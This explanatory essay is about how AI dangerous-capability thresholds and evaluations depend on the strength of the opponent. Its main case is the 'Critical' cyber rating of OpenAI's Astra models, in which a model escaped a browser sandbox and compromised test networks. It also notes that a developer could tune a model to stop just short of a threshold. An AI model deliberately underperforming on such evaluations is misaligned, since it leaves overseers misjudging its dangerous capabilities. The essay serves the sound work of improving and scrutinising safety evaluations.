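Danger thresholds can also specify how strong the opponent is. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which abilities trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the framework's highest level, Critical, in cybersecurity, and either is enough. A model meets the first if it can, "without human intervention", develop exploits (working attacks) for previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It meets the second if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

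This is better than a threshold of "can carry out cyberattacks", which a model could meet by guessing a weak password. But it depends heavily on the word "hardened", which OpenAI doesn't define there or in its earlier post on the subject. The closest it comes is the phrase "many well-protected systems" in its plain-language summary of the exploit condition. The summary also drops the requirement that the systems be critical, and it changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of the steps.

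In practice, whoever builds or chooses a test decides which targets count as hardened. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests behind its rating and made the final judgement. A company in that position could release a model sooner by deciding that the targets it had beaten weren't truly hardened. OpenAI erred on the side of caution. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was already tightening security and pausing work that fell short of the new rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after delaying parts of Astra's development and release. "Cannot rule out" is a good standard when the threshold is vaguely worded, because doubt about what counts as "hardened" then leads to more protection. However, the wording doesn't guarantee that the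 next company will apply it that way.

### The Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and later GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the AI Security Institute found that its results supported the rating. Irregular, which tested only GPT-6 Astra, reported that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These conclusions seem to clash because they come from tests against different targets.

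| | OpenAI | AI Security Institute | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | Current software and devices |
| Notable result | Took over a computer through the browser; gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account | Control of the research computers in every completed run | Unknown flaws in a database system, a browser component and a phone |
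| Protections missing | None mentioned | A security team, one Windows protection and the latest patches | The browser's sandbox, in the browser case |
| Conclusion | Critical | Supports the Critical rating | No success against fully hardened targets |

Irregular's browser result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the two tests used different set-ups. Irregular's test ran with the sandbox switched off. The sandbox is the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, so without it even a successful attack could not count as a complete break-in. In OpenAI's test, the model escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

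The rest of the disagreement is largely about the meaning of "hardened". Irregular's phone was modern and up to date, and the database flaw was present in the latest release at the time. Many people would call such products well protected. If that makes them hardened, Irregular's own findings count towards OpenAI's exploit condition. Irregular seems to mean something stricter by "fully hardened", but its assessment doesn't define the phrase either. The model solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, but there were so few of them that it might still succeed against a third of such targets.

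The case for the rating is stronger on the condition about end-to-end attacks. In the institute's test, the models received a general goal, had no human help and devised their own methods, which is close to what OpenAI's wording describes. The main objection is that Zero Energy lacked some protections and gave the models a head start. The network qualifies as hardened in the usual sense, which refers to what the owner does in advance, but a reader who thinks a hardened target must have people watching it would reject the evidence altogether.

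There is less public evidence for the exploit condition. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, and two targets seem too few to count as "many", though its full investigation may have covered more. It also calls the assessments "expert-led", so it is unclear how much the experts steered the model. The rating doesn't depend on the exploit condition, because meeting either condition is enough.

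### Making a threshold more precise

A company could keep the general wording of its threshold and add a dated list of reference targets. For end-to-end attacks, the list might contain five networks that meet a named security standard and have patches no more than 14 days old, including two with a security team on duty. An outside body such as the AI Security Institute could choose the networks and keep some of them secret, so that developers can't prepare a model for them or stop just short of the threshold.

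The company also needs to decide how often the model must succeed. One success in 100 attempts is enough to show that a model "can" do something, and it may be enough for a state that can keep trying unnoticed. A company worried about criminals who attack monitored networks could reasonably require a higher rate.

Any such list goes out of date. If "hardened" always means the best defences available, a model could drop below the Critical level because security experts have invented a better defence, even if hardly anyone has installed it. If the definition stays fixed at the defences of 2026, models that could harm only obsolete systems will eventually count as Critical. The list should follow the defences that important organisations actually have, which requires surveys like those governments already run on basic security.

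### Thresholds that start from the model or the attacker

Google DeepMind bases its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, on the model's capabilities. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines them by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities it would need to do so. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version still uses these levels, and its misuse section covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

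The general definition depends on the opponent, though it doesn't mention one. A model needs far less capability to shut down a clinic with unpatched servers than to shut down a power company with a security team, so the minimum capability that meets the definition depends on which victims the analysts had in mind. If those victims improve their defences, the minimum rises even though the definition stays the same.

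For manipulation, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) describes the concern as models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes contexts. Specifying the context narrows the audience but doesn't establish how wary those people are. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strong warning about partisan bias cut the share of people who gave up their mistaken belief by more than a third, so a model near the danger threshold could score above or below it depending on what participants had read beforehand.

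In biology, Anthropic specifies the attacker's background and a baseline of 2023 tools, which determines who takes part in a trial and what the control group may use. Testers still have to choose the laboratory conditions. A beginner at an equipped bench faces a much weaker opponent than one who has to buy the equipment and get DNA orders past a screening system, and the same model could provide significant uplift in the first case and none in the second.

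### What the STREAM standard requires

Whatever the threshold, outsiders can check a company's judgement only if the company reports its tests in enough detail. Companies' safety policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include these tests, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found no widely used standard for documenting them. They consulted 23 experts and proposed a standard for judging the quality of reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are mostly sets of scored questions or tasks. It does not cover the quality of the benchmarks themselves.

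The checklist has 28 items, though some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. The items fall into six groups:

- *Threat relevance*: which threat the test is about, what results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question.
- *Construction and scoring*: how many questions there are, how the graders work and how far they agree.
- *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the methods used to get the best performance.
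- *Performance*: averages, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
- *Baseline*: how people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison.
- *Interpretation*: the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, forecasts, the time allowed for analysis before release, and notable disagreements.

The standard already covers much of the opponent in a written biology test, where the questions serve as the opponent. A sample shows what the questions are like, and the human baseline shows how hard they are. The standard leaves out more when a test includes something that can react. None of its 28 items covers who could notice the attacker, what happened if someone did, where the attacker started, or when someone last updated the defences.

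McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to areas such as cybersecurity. A seventh group could cover the details that testers should write down before the first run, including the defences, when they were last updated and the consequences of being noticed. It should also include how often the judge, filter or detector flagged harmless cases, and how the opponent differed from real targets.

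Existing items would need only small changes. The item on other test conditions could ask for results against a weaker and a stronger opponent. The item on what would establish or rule out an ability should require the strength of the opponent, because the same score supports different conclusions at different strengths:

| | Weak opponent | Strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | Shows a danger to weak targets only | Good evidence of a dangerous ability |
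| Model fails repeatedly | Good evidence that the ability is absent, if elicitation was thorough | Leaves weaker targets in doubt |

The item on disagreements would have been useful for Astra. A report that followed it would have put Irregular's conclusion next to OpenAI's rating and explained what each meant by "hardened".

Publishing a full description of a network's defences could help attackers, and a future model might learn the layout of a test range from it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. This would work well for describing opponents, because the institute could confirm that a network met a named standard and had a security team on duty without publishing a map of it.

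*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Someone could do the same for hacking results and count how many reports state whether anyone was monitoring the network.

### A checklist for readers

Someone who has only a published result, and no chance to question the testers, can still learn a good deal by asking the following.

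1. **What stood in the model's way?** If a report on a hacking test doesn't mention a security team, there probably wasn't one, since building a test without one is much easier.
2. **Where did the model start?** "Broke into a network" may mean that it started inside.
3. **What happened when someone noticed?** If nothing did, the score contains no information about how well the model hides.
4. **How many attempts were there, and is the figure typical?** Times and costs in headlines often come from the best run. For a score of zero, divide three by the number of attempts to get a rough upper limit on the success rate.
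5. **Were the safeguards on?** A test without them is the right one for a thief who has stolen the model, and too pessimistic for most customers of the public version.
6. **How hard did the testers try?** This matters most when the result is reassuring. A failure with a small budget and no tools is weak evidence that the model is safe.
7. **What is the comparison?** Look for a control arm in an uplift trial, a comparison group in a persuasion test and a false alarm rate in a deception test. If the report claims progress since an older model, check that both models faced the same opponent.
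8. **Who chose the opponent, and when?** A description that the testers wrote before the first run is more trustworthy than one they wrote after seeing the score. It also helps if the people who built the opponent don't sell the model or the defence.
9. **How old are the model and the opponent?** A test of last year's model against this year's patches can be too reassuring for two separate reasons.
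10. **Does the conclusion concern the same opponent as the test?** If the test used an unwatched network and the conclusion mentions banks or power stations, look for the evidence that connects them. If there is none, the test supports only the claim about the unwatched network.
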